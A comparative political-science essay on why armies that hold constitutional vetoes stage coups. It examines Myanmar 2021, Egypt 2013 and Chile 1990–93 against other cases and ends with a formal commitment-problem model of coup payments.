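But the generals expected public opposition to the coup. Jaffrey notes that they cut phone and internet services and deployed troops heavily in the main cities. They also remembered 1988, when people resisted a military takeover and soldiers reportedly killed thousands. They most likely expected to suppress any protests, as they had then, and underestimated how long and how widely people would resist. This helps explain why a coup looked worth the risk, but not why they wanted one.

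### An assessment published six days before the coup

*Ruling but not Governing* (Bünte 2021) gave a detailed account of why Myanmar's arrangement had lasted. It was accepted in December 2020 and appeared online on 26 January 2021. Bünte argued that the army had not intended to rule directly and had "learned, over time, to live with competition". Its safeguards let it lose elections without losing what it cared about most. As evidence he cited the 2015 election, several by-elections and the army's failure to respond when opposition parties urged it to step in around the 2020 vote.

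The coup showed that he was wrong about how far the army would tolerate competition. But he had also described deep mistrust between Suu Kyi and Min Aung Hlaing and written that the risk of a coup had remained high. His account of the army's powers is still useful.

Bünte's evidence came mostly from elections that the army could tolerate losing. The army's behaviour in 2015 showed that it would accept an NLD government while it thought its remaining safeguards were adequate, but not what it would do after watching the NLD work around them for five years. Bünte recorded these workarounds and the army's anger at them, but he took the army's giving way each time as a sign that it was adapting, when it may have been losing patience.

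Bünte also treated the army largely as a single institution. He cited its extension of Min Aung Hlaing's term until 2021 as an example of its independence from civilians, but did not consider what the commander might do as that date approached. Min Aung Hlaing had also given a public warning days before the vote, when he accused the government of "unacceptable mistakes" and suggested that the army might not accept the result. The importance of that remark is easier to see now than it was in December 2020, and Bünte finished revising the article before the confrontation of January.

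### The emergency and the first resistance

In the early hours of 1 February, soldiers detained President Win Myint, Suu Kyi and other senior NLD figures. They sealed off parliament and confined its newly elected members to their guesthouses in the capital. The army then announced that Myint Swe, a former general and the vice-president nominated by the army's members of parliament, was acting president. He met the military members of the National Defence and Security Council, declared a one-year emergency and transferred power to Min Aung Hlaing.

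The army said all this was lawful because the arrest had left the presidency vacant and the officials who ignored its fraud claims had tried to take over the country's sovereignty by "wrongful forcible means". Some critics of the coup accepted part of this argument. The National's *Myanmar's coup was legal and therein lies Aung San Suu Kyi's problem* quotes the political analyst Maung Zarni, who called the takeover a coup but also "constitutional", because the army had written the rules.

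Most of the legal analysis goes against the army's interpretation. Harding considers it shaky in *Constitutional implications of Myanmar’s Coup on 1 February 2021* (2021). Crouch argues in *The Illegality of Myanmar’s Coup* (2021) that the presidency was not vacant, because Win Myint had not resigned and none of the other grounds applied. The constitution does allow for a vacancy by "any other cause", but if this included arrest by the army, the commander-in-chief could replace any president at will. Noel adds that prosecutors did not charge Win Myint until 3 February, two days after the army replaced him.

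Noel also notes that the rules for a local emergency expressly allow the president to consult only the military side of the council when not everyone can attend, but those for a national emergency contain no such exception. The president must also report a national emergency to parliament, but the old parliament's term had ended on 31 January and the new one had not yet met. Noel thinks the army probably chose the date for this reason.

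The NLD had refused to convene the council, which denied the army a chance to press for an emergency by legal means. This did not protect the government once soldiers were willing to arrest the president and replace him with one of their own. The generals still cared enough about the constitution to imitate its procedure, perhaps because they hoped this would make officials and foreign governments more willing to deal with them.

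The NLD quickly published a statement in Suu Kyi's name urging people to protest. Siow reported in *Myanmar coup* that within days residents of Yangon, the country's largest city, were making noise together to show they opposed the army.

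## Egypt 2013 and Chile 1990–1993: two cases that break the pattern

Myanmar's generals seized power while their veto was secure, although their opponents had been working around it. Egypt's army had even less to complain about when it overthrew President Mohamed Morsi on 3 July 2013, because his allies had written its privileges into the constitution seven months earlier. In Chile, civilians investigated the army commander's family, documented his regime's killings and tried to regain control over officers' careers. The army twice mobilised its troops in response but did not seize power.

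### The generals' declaration of June 2012

Egypt's army had governed directly since February 2011, when mass protests forced President Hosni Mubarak to hand power to the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, a committee of top commanders. In June 2012, as Egyptians voted for his successor, the commanders prepared to keep much of that power. On 14 June they revived the National Defence Council, a body that had rarely met. Human rights groups denounced this as an attempt to dominate the state before an elected president took over, according to Arab Reform Initiative's *Coup-proofing Strategies in Turkey and Egypt*. On 17 June, as voting ended, the commanders amended the interim constitution.

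The Supreme Council of the Armed Forces' *Constitutional Declaration* (2012) gave the council sole control over the army's affairs, including the appointment of its leaders. It also fixed the council's current membership, so a new president could not take control of it by replacing members. The president needed the council's approval to declare war or to use troops against unrest at home. With parliament dissolved, the council took over legislation until voters elected a new parliament. It could also appoint a new assembly to draft the permanent constitution if the existing assembly failed, and its head could object to any clause and take the dispute to the constitutional court. The lawyer Gianluca Parolin, interviewed for Egypt Today's *The Constitutional Addendum Dissected*, called the result a "double-sovereignty system".

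Morsi, the Muslim Brotherhood's candidate, took office on 30 June 2012. On 12 August he retired the army's chief of staff and Field Marshal Hussein Tantawi, who was defence minister and head of the council. The same day he repealed the June amendments and gave himself the council's executive and legislative powers (Messieh, 2012, *President Mohamed Morsi's Constitutional Declaration*).

Morsi took more from the army at once than Sharif or Suu Kyi ever did, yet Egypt's army did not resist. Militants had killed sixteen soldiers in Sinai a week earlier, which embarrassed the high command. Morsi also chose Tantawi's successor from within the council, General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, the head of military intelligence. Sharif had promoted his intelligence chief too, but Egypt's other commanders accepted the choice, probably because several of them stood to rise as the older generation left.

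### What the December constitution guaranteed

An assembly dominated by Morsi's Islamist allies wrote the new constitution, which voters approved in December 2012. The constitution required the defence minister, who was also the commander-in-chief, to be a serving officer. The National Defence Council, where officers held about half the seats, was to discuss the military budget and had to be consulted on laws about the armed forces. Military courts could still try civilians for crimes that harmed the armed forces.

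These articles protected the army's reserved domains but did not restore the wider tutelary powers the generals had claimed in June. The army could largely run itself, but it no longer had a formal right to make laws or to stop the president from sending troops into the streets. Morsi also kept the right to choose which officer became defence minister, so the settlement gave more to the army as an institution than to any particular general.

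### From the protests to 3 July

Opposition to Morsi grew after November 2012, when he exempted his decrees from judicial review. In January 2013 al-Sisi warned publicly that conflict between political groups could cause the state to collapse. A petition campaign for an early presidential election then called protests for 30 June, the anniversary of Morsi's inauguration, and huge crowds turned out.

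On 1 July al-Sisi gave the politicians 48 hours to meet the people's demands and said the army would otherwise impose its own plan. Morsi refused to give way, insisting that he was the legitimate president. On 3 July soldiers detained him, and al-Sisi announced that the army was suspending the constitution and making the head of the constitutional court interim president. The interim president's *Constitutional Declaration dated 8 July 2013* (2013) cites the army command's statement of 3 July as part of its basis. Popular support did not make this seizure of power legal, although many Egyptians objected to calling it a coup because so many people had demanded it.

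### Did the army doubt its guarantees?

The generals had reason to distrust Morsi's promises. He had repealed the June declaration after less than two months, and the party that had written the December guarantees might later have tried to remove them. Myanmar's generals may have faced a similar commitment problem. The constitution that followed the coup also suggests that this problem mattered in Egypt, since for two presidential terms it required the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces to approve the choice of defence minister, approval Morsi had not needed when he replaced Tantawi.

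But as in Pakistan, the settlement is better evidence of what the generals wanted than of why they acted. In June 2013 Morsi was not trying to reduce the army's budget, its courts or its control of the defence ministry. Al-Sisi's ultimatum was about the protesters' demands, and he had publicly warned of disorder in January, months before he used it to justify a coup. The officers also suspended the constitution that contained their guarantees, so they apparently did not think they needed it for protection.

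The coup is also hard to explain as a delayed response to the curtailment of August 2012. The generals who lost most from the curtailment had retired by the time of the coup, and the man who led the coup had gained his post because of the curtailment.

Abd Rabou (2016), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Middle East*, says Morsi used most of the strategies that Paul Chambers and Aurel Croissant recommended for controlling an army: appeasement, monitoring, choosing officers for their background or loyalties, and sanctions. Morsi still fell three days after the protests began. Abd Rabou attributes his fall to the polarisation between Islamists and liberals, which left him vulnerable, and notes that a large part of the population welcomed the army's intervention.

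The Arab Reform Initiative study puts more weight on fear of revolution. It argues that since 1952 Egypt's rulers had worried mainly about coups, but the 2011 uprising made the generals fear the public instead. They responded after 2013 by uniting security agencies that earlier rulers had deliberately kept apart. Most of this evidence concerns what al-Sisi did after he took power, and the interviews date from 2022. It still fits what he said in January 2013.

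Public opinion probably affected when the army acted more than any change in what the army wanted. ConstitutionNet's *The Egyptian Constitutional Declaration Dated 17 June 2012* explains that the declaration revived aims the generals had first set out in November 2011 and then dropped after popular protest. So the officers had wanted a political role for some time, and by the summer of 2013 crowds were asking them to step in.

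Egypt gives the claim little support on the four questions used for the earlier cases. Morsi had reduced the army's powers eleven months before the coup, but he had since restored a good part of them. No known record shows when al-Sisi decided to act or that the loss of those powers motivated him. He did try a milder step, the ultimatum, but he used it to demand a political settlement rather than the return of the army's powers.

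### A commander the president could not dismiss

Chile's president, Patricio Aylwin, was trying to change much more than Morsi was in 2013, and he had less power to do it. He could not remove Pinochet, because the constitution protected Pinochet's post as army commander. *What Remains of Pinochet's Chile* points out that Pinochet's regime had also arranged for nine appointed senators, who denied Aylwin's coalition a majority in the upper house. The electoral system helped the parties of the right win about a third of the seats in Congress.

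Within these limits, Aylwin still reduced the army's independence. In his first year he created a commission to investigate deaths and disappearances under military rule, removed a general, and used his say over senior promotions against the army's wishes. *Informe de Análisis* (1990), an internal report by his Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, counted all three as successes.

The army's reaction depended on which of its interests was at stake. Weeks (2000), in *The Long Road to Civilian Supremacy over the Military*, ranks those interests by how much officers cared about them, with the army's institutional integrity and constitutional role at the top and disaster relief near the bottom. After a natural disaster killed more than a hundred people in Santiago in 1993, Aylwin avoided declaring a state of catastrophe, which would have put an army general in charge of the area. Officers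 resented this but complained to the Defence Ministry, which they bypassed when the matter involved their commander.

### The cheques and the confinement to barracks

In October 1990 the lower house set up a commission to find out why the army had paid three cheques to Pinochet's eldest son. The son had been a partner in Valmoval, a company that the army bought for several million dollars, and public officials were not allowed to do business with the president's relatives. Many in the government hoped the scandal would force Pinochet to resign.

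Pinochet was already considering a negotiated retirement, but only after the commission on deaths and disappearances had reported. On 19 December he sent General Jorge Ballerino to see the defence minister, Patricio Rojas. Weeks writes that Rojas demanded Pinochet's immediate resignation, which Rojas publicly denied. That evening Pinochet confined every soldier in the country to barracks, which armies do before battle and sometimes before a rebellion. The army called it an exercise in security, readiness and coordination.

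The government did not expect it. Officers in neighbouring Argentina had rebelled sixteen days earlier. Everyone involved later denied having feared a coup, but Weeks says nobody knew at the time what would happen. Aylwin did not call the National Security Council, because a tied vote there would have made him look weak. Instead, Enrique Correa, the government's general secretary, negotiated with Ballerino and left Rojas out.

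The government conceded a lot. A senior socialist senator helped the lower house's commission write a report that cleared Pinochet of knowing about any crime, and the commission did not make him testify. The case then went to state agencies that ministers expected to keep it out of public view for years.

The internal report, dated two days after the confinement, concluded that the government gained ground when it kept the army's obedience to civilians separate from the investigation of past crimes. When the government mixed the two by hinting that Pinochet should go, he could tell his officers that the investigators were attacking the whole army. The report advised ministers not even to suggest his resignation and to let time weaken him.

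Ministers continued the investigation of the dictatorship's killings. The commission reported in early 1991, and on 27 March Aylwin presented its findings to the National Security Council. In a written statement, the army rejected the report and said it saw no reason to ask forgiveness, but it kept its troops in their barracks.

### Black berets near the palace

On 28 May 1993 the government newspaper *La Nación* reported that the cheque case had reopened. The State Defence Council, an autonomous body of government lawyers, had taken it to the criminal courts. Ballerino showed the front page to Pinochet, who took it for an orchestrated attack, according to El Mercurio de Valparaíso's *Los cheques del hijo de Pinochet y el episodio del "Boinazo"* (2016). Commandos in combat dress and black berets then surrounded the armed forces building near the presidential palace while the generals met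 inside. Chileans named the episode the *boinazo*, from the word for beret.

The military had other grievances besides the cheques. Courts were summoning officers over human rights cases, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 1992 that the 1978 amnesty did not cover cases in which the victim was still missing. Aylwin had also proposed a law that would let the president retire officers and change how they won promotion. Ministerio Secretaría General de Gobierno's *Tensiones cívico-militares* (1993), a digest of that week's press, records the military's fear that a president would use this power to purge everyone who had served the old regime.

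Aylwin was in Europe, so his interior minister, Enrique Krauss, dealt with the army as acting president. *Gobierno de Patricio Aylwin y las Fuerzas Armadas, tensiones y conflictos* (Espinosa Farías, 2019), an undergraduate thesis that draws on the period's press and archives, includes an official record of the talks. Ballerino asked for a quick end to the cheque case, a new amnesty, better treatment for officers whom judges summoned, and changes to the bill. Krauss offered to make the summonses less conspicuous and put an army lawyer in touch with the head of the State Defence Council. He replied that Aylwin had already rejected an amnesty, but he promised to pass on the request. Correa publicly denied that anyone was negotiating.

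On 14 July a judge closed the investigation into the cheques. Aylwin then proposed a law to protect the identity of anyone who revealed where missing people were. It failed because victims' families thought it went too far and officers wanted it to go further, and the army did not get its amnesty. In April, before the troops appeared, Aylwin had already weakened the bill on officers' careers by dropping the changes to promotions and requiring the president to consider the commander's opinion before retiring anyone.

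### What restrained Chile's army

The army's allies could block the proposal that most threatened it. In the week of the *boinazo*, the right-wing senator Sergio Diez predicted that the Senate would reject even the weakened bill. Thailand's appointed senators had protected the army there in a similar way until Pheu Thai tried to replace them, but Aylwin could not change Chile's Senate without votes from the right.

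These allies were useful to Pinochet in a dispute over a bill, but they would have been much less likely to support a coup. The government's 1990 report found no risk that the old pro-Pinochet bloc would re-form, although the government wanted a firmer commitment to democracy from the right. Andrés Allamand, who led one of the two main right-wing parties, angered the army in May 1993 by complaining that it interfered in the right's decisions. The journalist Ascanio Cavallo pointed to a longer-term danger for the officers, which was that the right was heading for a poor election result and a later government might then be able to dismantle the system the officers had left behind.

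Concessions also made a coup less useful. Pinochet's demands were mostly limited, such as keeping his son out of court, and a government could meet them without giving up office. Pressure still worked, unlike in Turkey in 1980. But giving in had a serious drawback, because each success showed officers that turning out troops got results. Carlos Huneeus, a political scientist quoted by Espinosa Farías, thinks Krauss gave way too easily. *Los debates y confesiones de Aylwin con sus ministros*, by Mardones and Valenzuela, describes cabinet minutes from 24 June which show that Aylwin was pessimistic about the episode too.

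Huneeus may be right if a coup was never likely. In 1990 the government's analysts saw no conditions for a successful coup. The navy and air force were adapting to civilian rule and did not join either show of force. The stock market fell on the morning after the confinement to barracks but closed slightly up. A coup would also have overthrown a constitution that the officers had written themselves and that guaranteed Pinochet's post for seven more years. Unlike Musharraf in 1999, Pinochet could obey the law and keep his command.

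Pinochet's restraint does not prove that he was bluffing, because it came after ministers made concessions. He might have gone further if they had refused.

The four questions have very different answers in Chile than in Egypt. Before each show of force, civilians had already begun moving against the army's command and the legal safety of its members. Ballerino's requests are direct evidence that these moves motivated the officers. But there is no sign that the officers decided to seize power, and their milder steps got them part of what they wanted.

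### Neither necessary nor sufficient

An army can stage a coup even when nobody is curtailing its powers, as Egypt's did in 2013 and Turkey's did in 1980. The Turkish case has better records of what the commanders were thinking.

Curtailing an army's powers is also not enough to cause a coup. Chile's army did not stage one when Aylwin imposed his decisions on promotions and published the findings on the regime's killings. Chile could be called a weak test, since the bill on officers' careers never passed and the cheque case never reached a verdict, but in Egypt the curtailment was completed. Morsi abolished the generals' formal power over him in August 2012, and they let him. Pakistan's army had also accepted the loss of its chief without fighting back when Karamat left quietly in 1998.

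These cases disprove a strict rule, but they are consistent with curtailment making a coup more likely. An army will still probably push back when civilians threaten its command or its members' legal safety. A coup becomes a serious danger if the army's pressure stops working, its allies cannot block the change, and officers expect the public and the rest of the armed forces to go along. Two shows of force in Chile and one dismissal in Egypt are too few to establish how much each condition matters.

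## What the six cases share and where they differ

Five of the six armies seized power. Chile's did not, and it differed from the others in several ways at once.

| Case | Domain at issue | Civilian step | Time from step to coup or show of force | Milder means tried | Allied party | Public disorder | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey 1980 | Martial-law powers, which the army wanted to enlarge | None that reduced the army's powers | No step to count from; over eight months after the warning letter | Warning letter; list of security measures | None | Very high: 10 to 15 deaths a day by summer | Coup; three years of military rule |
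| Pakistan 1999 | Command of the army; India policy | Dismissal of the army chief | Hours | Private warnings to Sharif | None; Sharif, a former ally, had a two-thirds majority | Limited | Coup; Musharraf in power until 2008 |
| Thailand 2014 | Appointed Senate seats and, through them, the courts | Amendment for a fully elected Senate | Six months after a court blocked it | Court rulings; martial law; talks | Democrats: no convincing win since 1986 | High: at least 28 deaths | Coup; Prayut still prime minister after the 2019 election |
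| Myanmar 2021 | Powers and veto under the 2008 constitution | Failed amendments of March 2020 | Nearly eleven months; under three after the election | Fraud complaints; request for a special session; threats | USDP: 33 seats to the NLD's 396 | Low in the main cities; long-running ethnic conflicts | Coup, then civil war |
| Egypt 2013 | Command and law-making powers in 2012; nothing specific in 2013 | Tantawi's removal and repeal of the generals' declaration | Nearly eleven months | Public warning; 48-hour ultimatum | None | High: huge protests | Coup led by al-Sisi, who went on to rule |
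| Chile 1990–93 | Officers' legal safety; promotions and retirements | Cheque inquiry; human rights cases; bill on officers' careers | Two to three months in 1990; the day of a news report in 1993 | Talks; two shows of force | Right-wing parties: about a third of Congress, plus appointed senators | Low | No coup; civilian concessions |

### Which threats came closest

Across the six cases, civilians threatened five things: a policy field that the army ran, its control of promotions and command, its veto, its officers' personal safety, and institutions that allies controlled on its behalf. Pakistan was the only case in which such a step came within weeks of the coup. Musharraf's dismissal there threatened both the army's control of its command and his own safety.

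The armies tolerated a good deal of interference in policy. Myanmar's, for example, let the government take over local administration two years before the coup. Threats to its business interests may have mattered more. *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* (Fearon and Francois, 2026) points out that Suu Kyi's economic team was openly planning second-term reforms that would have weakened the military's hold on the economy. Sean Turnell, who advised her on economic policy, later said that the government had wanted to disperse economic power and that this had angered the military. He was well placed to know what the reforms threatened, but had less insight into how much they mattered to the generals, who jailed him after the coup.

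Armies were also slow to respond to threats to a veto. Pakistan's coup came thirty months after the abolition of the president's power of dissolution, and the coups in Egypt and Myanmar each came nearly eleven months after the civilian steps.

Threats to commanders and their safety drew the fastest reactions, within hours in Pakistan and within a day in Chile in 1993. This may be partly because a dismissal takes effect at once, whereas a constitutional amendment takes months, which gives an army time to lobby against it or vote it down. But armies did not always defend their commanders. Karamat and Tantawi left quietly, while Musharraf and Pinochet wanted to stay and had colleagues who would back them.

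Some threats came from inside the army. Turkish staff officers warned in 1980 that their juniors might act alone, and Pakistan's corps commanders feared a split. Fearon and Francois note that in Myanmar the NLD won Kengtung, a township where many registered voters were serving soldiers. The Diplomat's *Why Did the Tatmadaw's War Fighters Seize Power* (2021) suggests the generals feared Suu Kyi's influence was spreading into the ranks. The secret ballot makes this hard to check, but it would explain why an election worried an army whose formal powers did not depend on winning it.

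*Transforming Civil-Military Relations* (Croissant 2021) divides political decisions into five areas: elite recruitment (who holds office), public policy, internal security, national defence and military organisation. In Thailand, Egypt and Myanmar, the immediate dispute was over elite recruitment. Turkey's was partly about this too, since parliament could not choose a president. Pakistan's coup is the only one of the five in which the immediate dispute was over the army's own organisation. The claim that armies seize power to protect their reserved domains therefore describes Pakistan much better than the other four. Those armies seem to have cared more about who governed the country, a much broader interest that almost any election can threaten.

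### When pressure stops working

All five coups came after the army had tried pressure and failed, whereas Chile's army got much of what it asked for and did not stage a coup. No other pattern fits the six cases as well, but this one is partly trivial, because an army that can get what it wants by asking does not need a coup.

We can learn more from the pattern if the officers would have stopped had civilians given way. That is plausible in Pakistan, where Sharif could have left Musharraf in his post. It is less plausible in Turkey, where Evren expected his warning letter to change nothing, or in Egypt, where al-Sisi gave the politicians two days to settle a conflict that had lasted for months. Officers who make a demand they expect civilians to refuse may be preparing the public for a coup rather than trying to avoid one.

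Armies also accepted many refusals. Suu Kyi avoided convening the National Defence and Security Council for almost five years, and Chile's officers never got their new amnesty. The armies in Myanmar and Chile still had other ways to press their case. Turkey's commanders had largely run out of such options by 1980, and Thailand's had by 2014. An army is probably more dangerous when it has no effective way left to get what it wants than when a particular request has failed.

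There is much less evidence that abolishing a milder means leads to a coup. Pakistan is the only case in which civilians had abolished one, and its army had passed up an early chance to recover it.

Croissant argues that the more formal prerogatives an army holds, the less it needs to challenge civilians informally. This fits Chile reasonably well, since Pinochet had legal protection and didn't need a coup to keep his job. Myanmar's army, however, had some of the most extensive formal powers anywhere and still relied on threats, because a veto could not make the NLD govern as the army wished.

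### Self's research on allied parties

An army that trusts the governing party has less need to make threats. Self (2022) argues in *Bounded Democratization* that an army's confidence in civilian rule depends on whether it trusts a party, and whether that party is organised well enough to survive the end of military rule and able to win power. Armies that lack this confidence try to limit political competition before they hand over power, for instance by banning rivals or creating appointed seats.

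Self scored each transition on nineteen yes-or-no questions, such as whether the military had designed the electoral system or barred major parties, and combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1. Thailand's 2007 transition ranked as the most restricted. He had no direct measure of trust, so he assumed armies trusted the parties they had ruled alongside. He measured a party's strength by its share of votes and seats and its control of local office. He used regression to test whether armies with stronger allies imposed fewer limits, controlling for factors such as inequality, military spending and past coups.

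The study's sample is smaller than the 525 transitions it reports, because it draws them from four datasets that cover much the same history and counts many of them more than once. Self had earlier put the number of transitions at nearly 150 in The Global Observatory. The regressions cover only transitions to a more competitive system. The strictest dataset, which includes only cases where the military ruled as an institution, contains 52 of these.

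In the strictest dataset, armies with stronger allied parties imposed fewer limits, and the result was statistically significant once Self added his controls. Armies with better-organised allies also imposed fewer limits, but not significantly so. A second dataset supported both findings, and a third did so more weakly. The fourth, which counts any dictatorship led by a former officer, showed little or no relationship. Self had expected this, because a retired officer who rules through civilians is not acting for the army as an institution.

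The relationship between party strength and restrictions is fairly loose. When Self splits the 52 transitions at the median party strength, 15 of the 26 with weaker parties were heavily restricted, compared with 11 of the 26 with stronger ones. That gap could easily be due to chance, although the regressions use information that the split discards. Turkey in 1983 is one of the exceptions, because its parties scored high but the transition was heavily restricted. This may be an artefact of the method, since Self used an average for the whole party system where an army had ruled without a party.

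Self does not claim to have shown that strong allies make armies more relaxed. Fearon and Francois suggest another possibility, that armies with popular allies also tend to control economic assets or political organisations, which could protect an army even if its ally lost.

The study is also about the terms on which armies leave office. Ryan and Powers point out that it does not directly explain why armies return to power. Self extends the argument to address this, saying that the lack of a strong allied party helps explain why democratisation failed in Egypt, Myanmar and Thailand.

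The Chilean case supports this extension. Self argues that a party can protect the army without winning if it has enough seats to block the army's opponents. The Chilean right had lost the presidency, but with the appointed senators it could stop the bill on officers' careers. Myanmar's army had no such protection against ordinary laws, including the one that made Suu Kyi state counsellor.

Electoral rules widened this difference. Chile's military regime designed a system that gave right-wing parties more seats, whereas Myanmar's generals used winner-take-all contests. By Self's figures, the NLD won 80% of the elected seats with 57% of the vote. The day after the coup, Self suggested that proportional representation might help persuade the army to return to barracks, because its party would win more seats.

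Thailand fits Self's theory less well. The Democrats were too weak to win, and the generals imposed strict limits in 2007, as the theory predicts. But the army's allies could block legislation, much as the Chilean army's allies could, and the army staged a coup anyway. The Democrats had been weak for decades, so their weakness cannot explain why the coup came in May 2014.

In Myanmar, the army's ally, the USDP, won fewer votes in 2020 than in 2015, according to Bünte. But the army had accepted a similar defeat in 2015. Turkey and Egypt had no allied party that could collapse. In Pakistan, the army no longer trusted its former ally, who had become too strong. So coups do not reliably follow the collapse of an allied party. An army without an ally who can win seems more inclined to intervene, but it can stay in that position for years without staging a coup.

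### Dates that closed the chance to act

In Pakistan and Myanmar, a coup would have been harder if the officers had waited. In Pakistan, replacement commanders would have arrived. In Myanmar, a new parliament would have convened, and Min Aung Hlaing was due to retire within months after that.

Fearon and Francois report that Myanmar's generals let it be known in January 2016 that they might stage a coup, because they objected to the plan to make Suu Kyi state counsellor. Than Shwe, the retired dictator who probably still had the final say, decided against it. The new post did more to undermine the constitution than anything the NLD did in the months before February 2021, so the size of the threat does not explain why the coup came in 2021 and not in 2016. Min Aung Hlaing's retirement might explain the timing, since it was only five months away when the coup took place. But the army also had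 less foreign goodwill to lose by 2021, because its attacks on the Rohingya had already damaged relations with the West.

The other coups fit this pattern poorly. Prayut was four months from retirement, but nothing suggests that May was his last chance. Turkey's commanders postponed their coup more than once and chose a Friday for convenience. In Egypt, the anniversary of Morsi's inauguration brought out the crowds, which gave the army an opportunity but did not set a deadline. Almost every coup happens close to some date that looks important afterwards, so a date should count only if the officers would have lost something they could not easily get back by missing it.

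The two coups with the clearest deadlines, in Pakistan and Myanmar, also had the least public disorder. In Turkey, Thailand and Egypt, serious unrest had made intervention more acceptable to part of the public. Croissant similarly observes that armies find it easier to resist civilian control when an elected government fails to govern effectively or important groups desert the democratic side. Coups may therefore commonly happen either when officers exploit a crisis that civilians cannot resolve or when officers act during relative calm because their own position is about to get worse. With only five coups, this division could be a coincidence.

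### How far to trust officers' explanations

Coup leaders choose their stated reasons partly to suit their audience. Yukawa, Kushima and Hidaka (2019), in *Coups, Justification, and Democracy*, collected the justifications for every successful coup from 1975 to 2014. Coup leaders began to cite democracy after the Cold War, when foreign governments became more hostile to coups, but this justification lost its usefulness in the later 2000s as that hostility faded. Thailand's generals followed the same pattern. Croissant notes that they promised to restore democracy in 2006 but spoke mainly of order and the monarchy in 2014. Both coups removed governments led by the same family, so the change in language probably reflects their audience more than their motives.

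Private testimony can be better, but it often comes late. In January 2026 an official familiar with Min Aung Hlaing's thinking said the general had felt justified because Suu Kyi was not listening to him (RNZ, 2026). This fits other accounts of their poor relationship, but five years had passed since the coup, and the official may have been repeating a story that Min Aung Hlaing had come to prefer.

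Inferring officers' motives from how they carried out a coup is also risky. Self argued in The Global Observatory that the Myanmar coup was more than one man's ambition, because it needed careful planning and a cohesive army, and because its timing stopped the NLD from taking office. But the planning shows only that officers cooperated, and the timing equally suited the commander, Min Aung Hlaing, who was close to retirement. Tea Circle's *Peering under the hood* argues that the coup seems illogical if the army is treated as a single actor, and that rival factions explain it better. The Statesman's *Accepting reality* reports that Min Aung Hlaing has since become president, which is consistent with personal ambition but does not explain why his colleagues supported him.

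Six cases are too few to separate the possible explanations, even with perfect evidence about motives. According to Malaysiakini's *Ambitious but cornered, Myanmar army chief took full power*, the commander in Myanmar faced retirement, the sidelining of the army's party and foreign calls for his trial all at the same time. In Chile, several conditions that could each have prevented a coup were present together: the government made concessions, the army's allies could block laws, the commander's job was safe for years and the streets were calm. To separate their effects, we would need cases in which only one was missing, such as a government that refused every concession to an army whose allies could still protect it in parliament.

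## Why a force that holds a veto may still seize power

Both an army with a veto and the government it supervises stand to lose from a coup. Officers who fail may go to prison, and even a successful coup disrupts the economy that pays them. Both sides should usually prefer some other arrangement, such as a bigger budget for the army or more control over promotions. Yet bargaining can fail even when both know all the relevant facts and neither wants a fight. This commitment problem arises when one side will be stronger later and cannot bind itself now to keep its promises then. Formal models can isolate this cause, which six historical cases cannot do, but the models show only that it could produce a coup.

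### Why soldiers do not believe a new democracy

*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) applies the problem to armies. In its model, a rich elite builds an army to repress the poor majority. When repression fails, the majority takes power through elections and inherits a large army it has no use for. The model divides time into periods of unspecified length, and the majority cannot disband the army until the period after it takes power.

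The soldiers must choose before then. If they stay loyal, they collect whatever the government pays them in the current period and then become ordinary workers. If they attempt a coup, they give up that pay. If the coup succeeds, they tax everyone as heavily as they can and share the proceeds forever. If it fails, the government disbands them and they become workers anyway.

The government would like to promise the soldiers a good income for years to come, and both sides would gain if the soldiers believed it, because a coup wastes output. But once the soldiers are disbanded, voters have no reason to keep paying them. Acemoglu and colleagues show that an informal agreement would not help, because such agreements normally last when each side can punish the other for breaking them, and disbanded soldiers cannot punish anyone. So when the soldiers decide whether to stage a coup, they consider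 only what they receive now.

### How much a government would have to pay

The payment that prevents a coup depends on four quantities. β (beta) is the weight that soldiers give to the next period compared with this one, so at β = 0.9 a payment of 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 today. γ (gamma) is the coup's chance of success. The last two are w, a soldier's income per period under military rule, and a, the same person's income after reform. Income is a simplification, since Acemoglu and colleagues note that real armies are more likely to care about senior officers' incomes, defence spending and foreign policy. Soldiers stay loyal if

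payment now ≥ β/(1−β) × γ × (w − a)

The difference w − a is what a soldier gains in each period of military rule, γ is the chance of getting it, and β/(1−β) adds up all the periods from the next one onwards.

Suppose β = 0.9, γ = 0.5, w = 3 and a = 1. The future then has a total weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the required payment is 9 × 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 9. But no government can pay more than 3, because a military regime already raises as much revenue as possible and gives all of it to the soldiers. Voters in the model always prefer to buy off a coup when they can afford to. With these numbers, they can afford it only if γ, the coup's chance of success, is at most one in six.

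The government can keep the soldiers loyal with a much smaller payment, 1.8 per period, if they believe it will continue for ever. The same soldiers with the same prospects would require 9 if they distrusted the government. An attempted coup brings them nothing in this period and then an even chance of 3 or 1 in every later period. That averages 2 per period, which is worth 20 from the next period onwards and 18 today. A permanent payment of 1.8 per period is also worth 18 today.

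A new democracy may therefore have to pay its soldiers more than the old elite did. The elite relied on the army to stay in power, so soldiers could expect the pay to continue.

### What a veto changes

Acemoglu and colleagues do not model tutelage, but their calculation extends easily to it. Suppose soldiers receive a steady payment and think there is a chance p that civilians will abolish the arrangement in the next period, too quickly for the soldiers to resist. All else equal, the required payment per period is 1.8 + 7.2p.

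The 7.2 comes from what soldiers would lose. If the arrangement survives, their position in the next period must be worth at least 18, or they would stage a coup then. If civilians abolish it, the soldiers earn 1 per period for ever, which is worth 10. The loss is 8, or 7.2 in today's terms. When p is zero the soldiers trust the arrangement completely, and the payment is 1.8. When p is 1 they expect immediate reform, and it is 9. A one-in-ten chance of abolition raises it to 2.52, which the government can still afford. Once p exceeds one in six, the payment passes 3 and no affordable sum will keep the soldiers loyal. (This matches the earlier one in six only by coincidence.)

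A veto discourages a coup by lowering p, the chance that the army loses its privileges by any route. But a legal veto over constitutional amendments blocks only one of those routes.

A veto over changes to the rules may also fail to protect the benefits officers get from them. If those benefits are worth 2 per period, the soldiers in the example prefer loyalty. If the benefits fall to 1.7 and the soldiers expect them to stay there, they prefer a coup even when p is zero. Myanmar's generals were perhaps in this position, since the NLD could not amend the constitution without them but could reduce their influence through ordinary laws.

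In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) question whether soldiers should expect reform at all. They argue that a government cannot disband an army overnight, so the continuing threat of a coup should give the government enough reason to keep paying its soldiers. This objection applies better to tutelage than to the original model, because officers under tutelage keep their weapons and commands for years. But the objection depends on the army remaining as much of a threat as it is now.

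### When a coup is becoming harder

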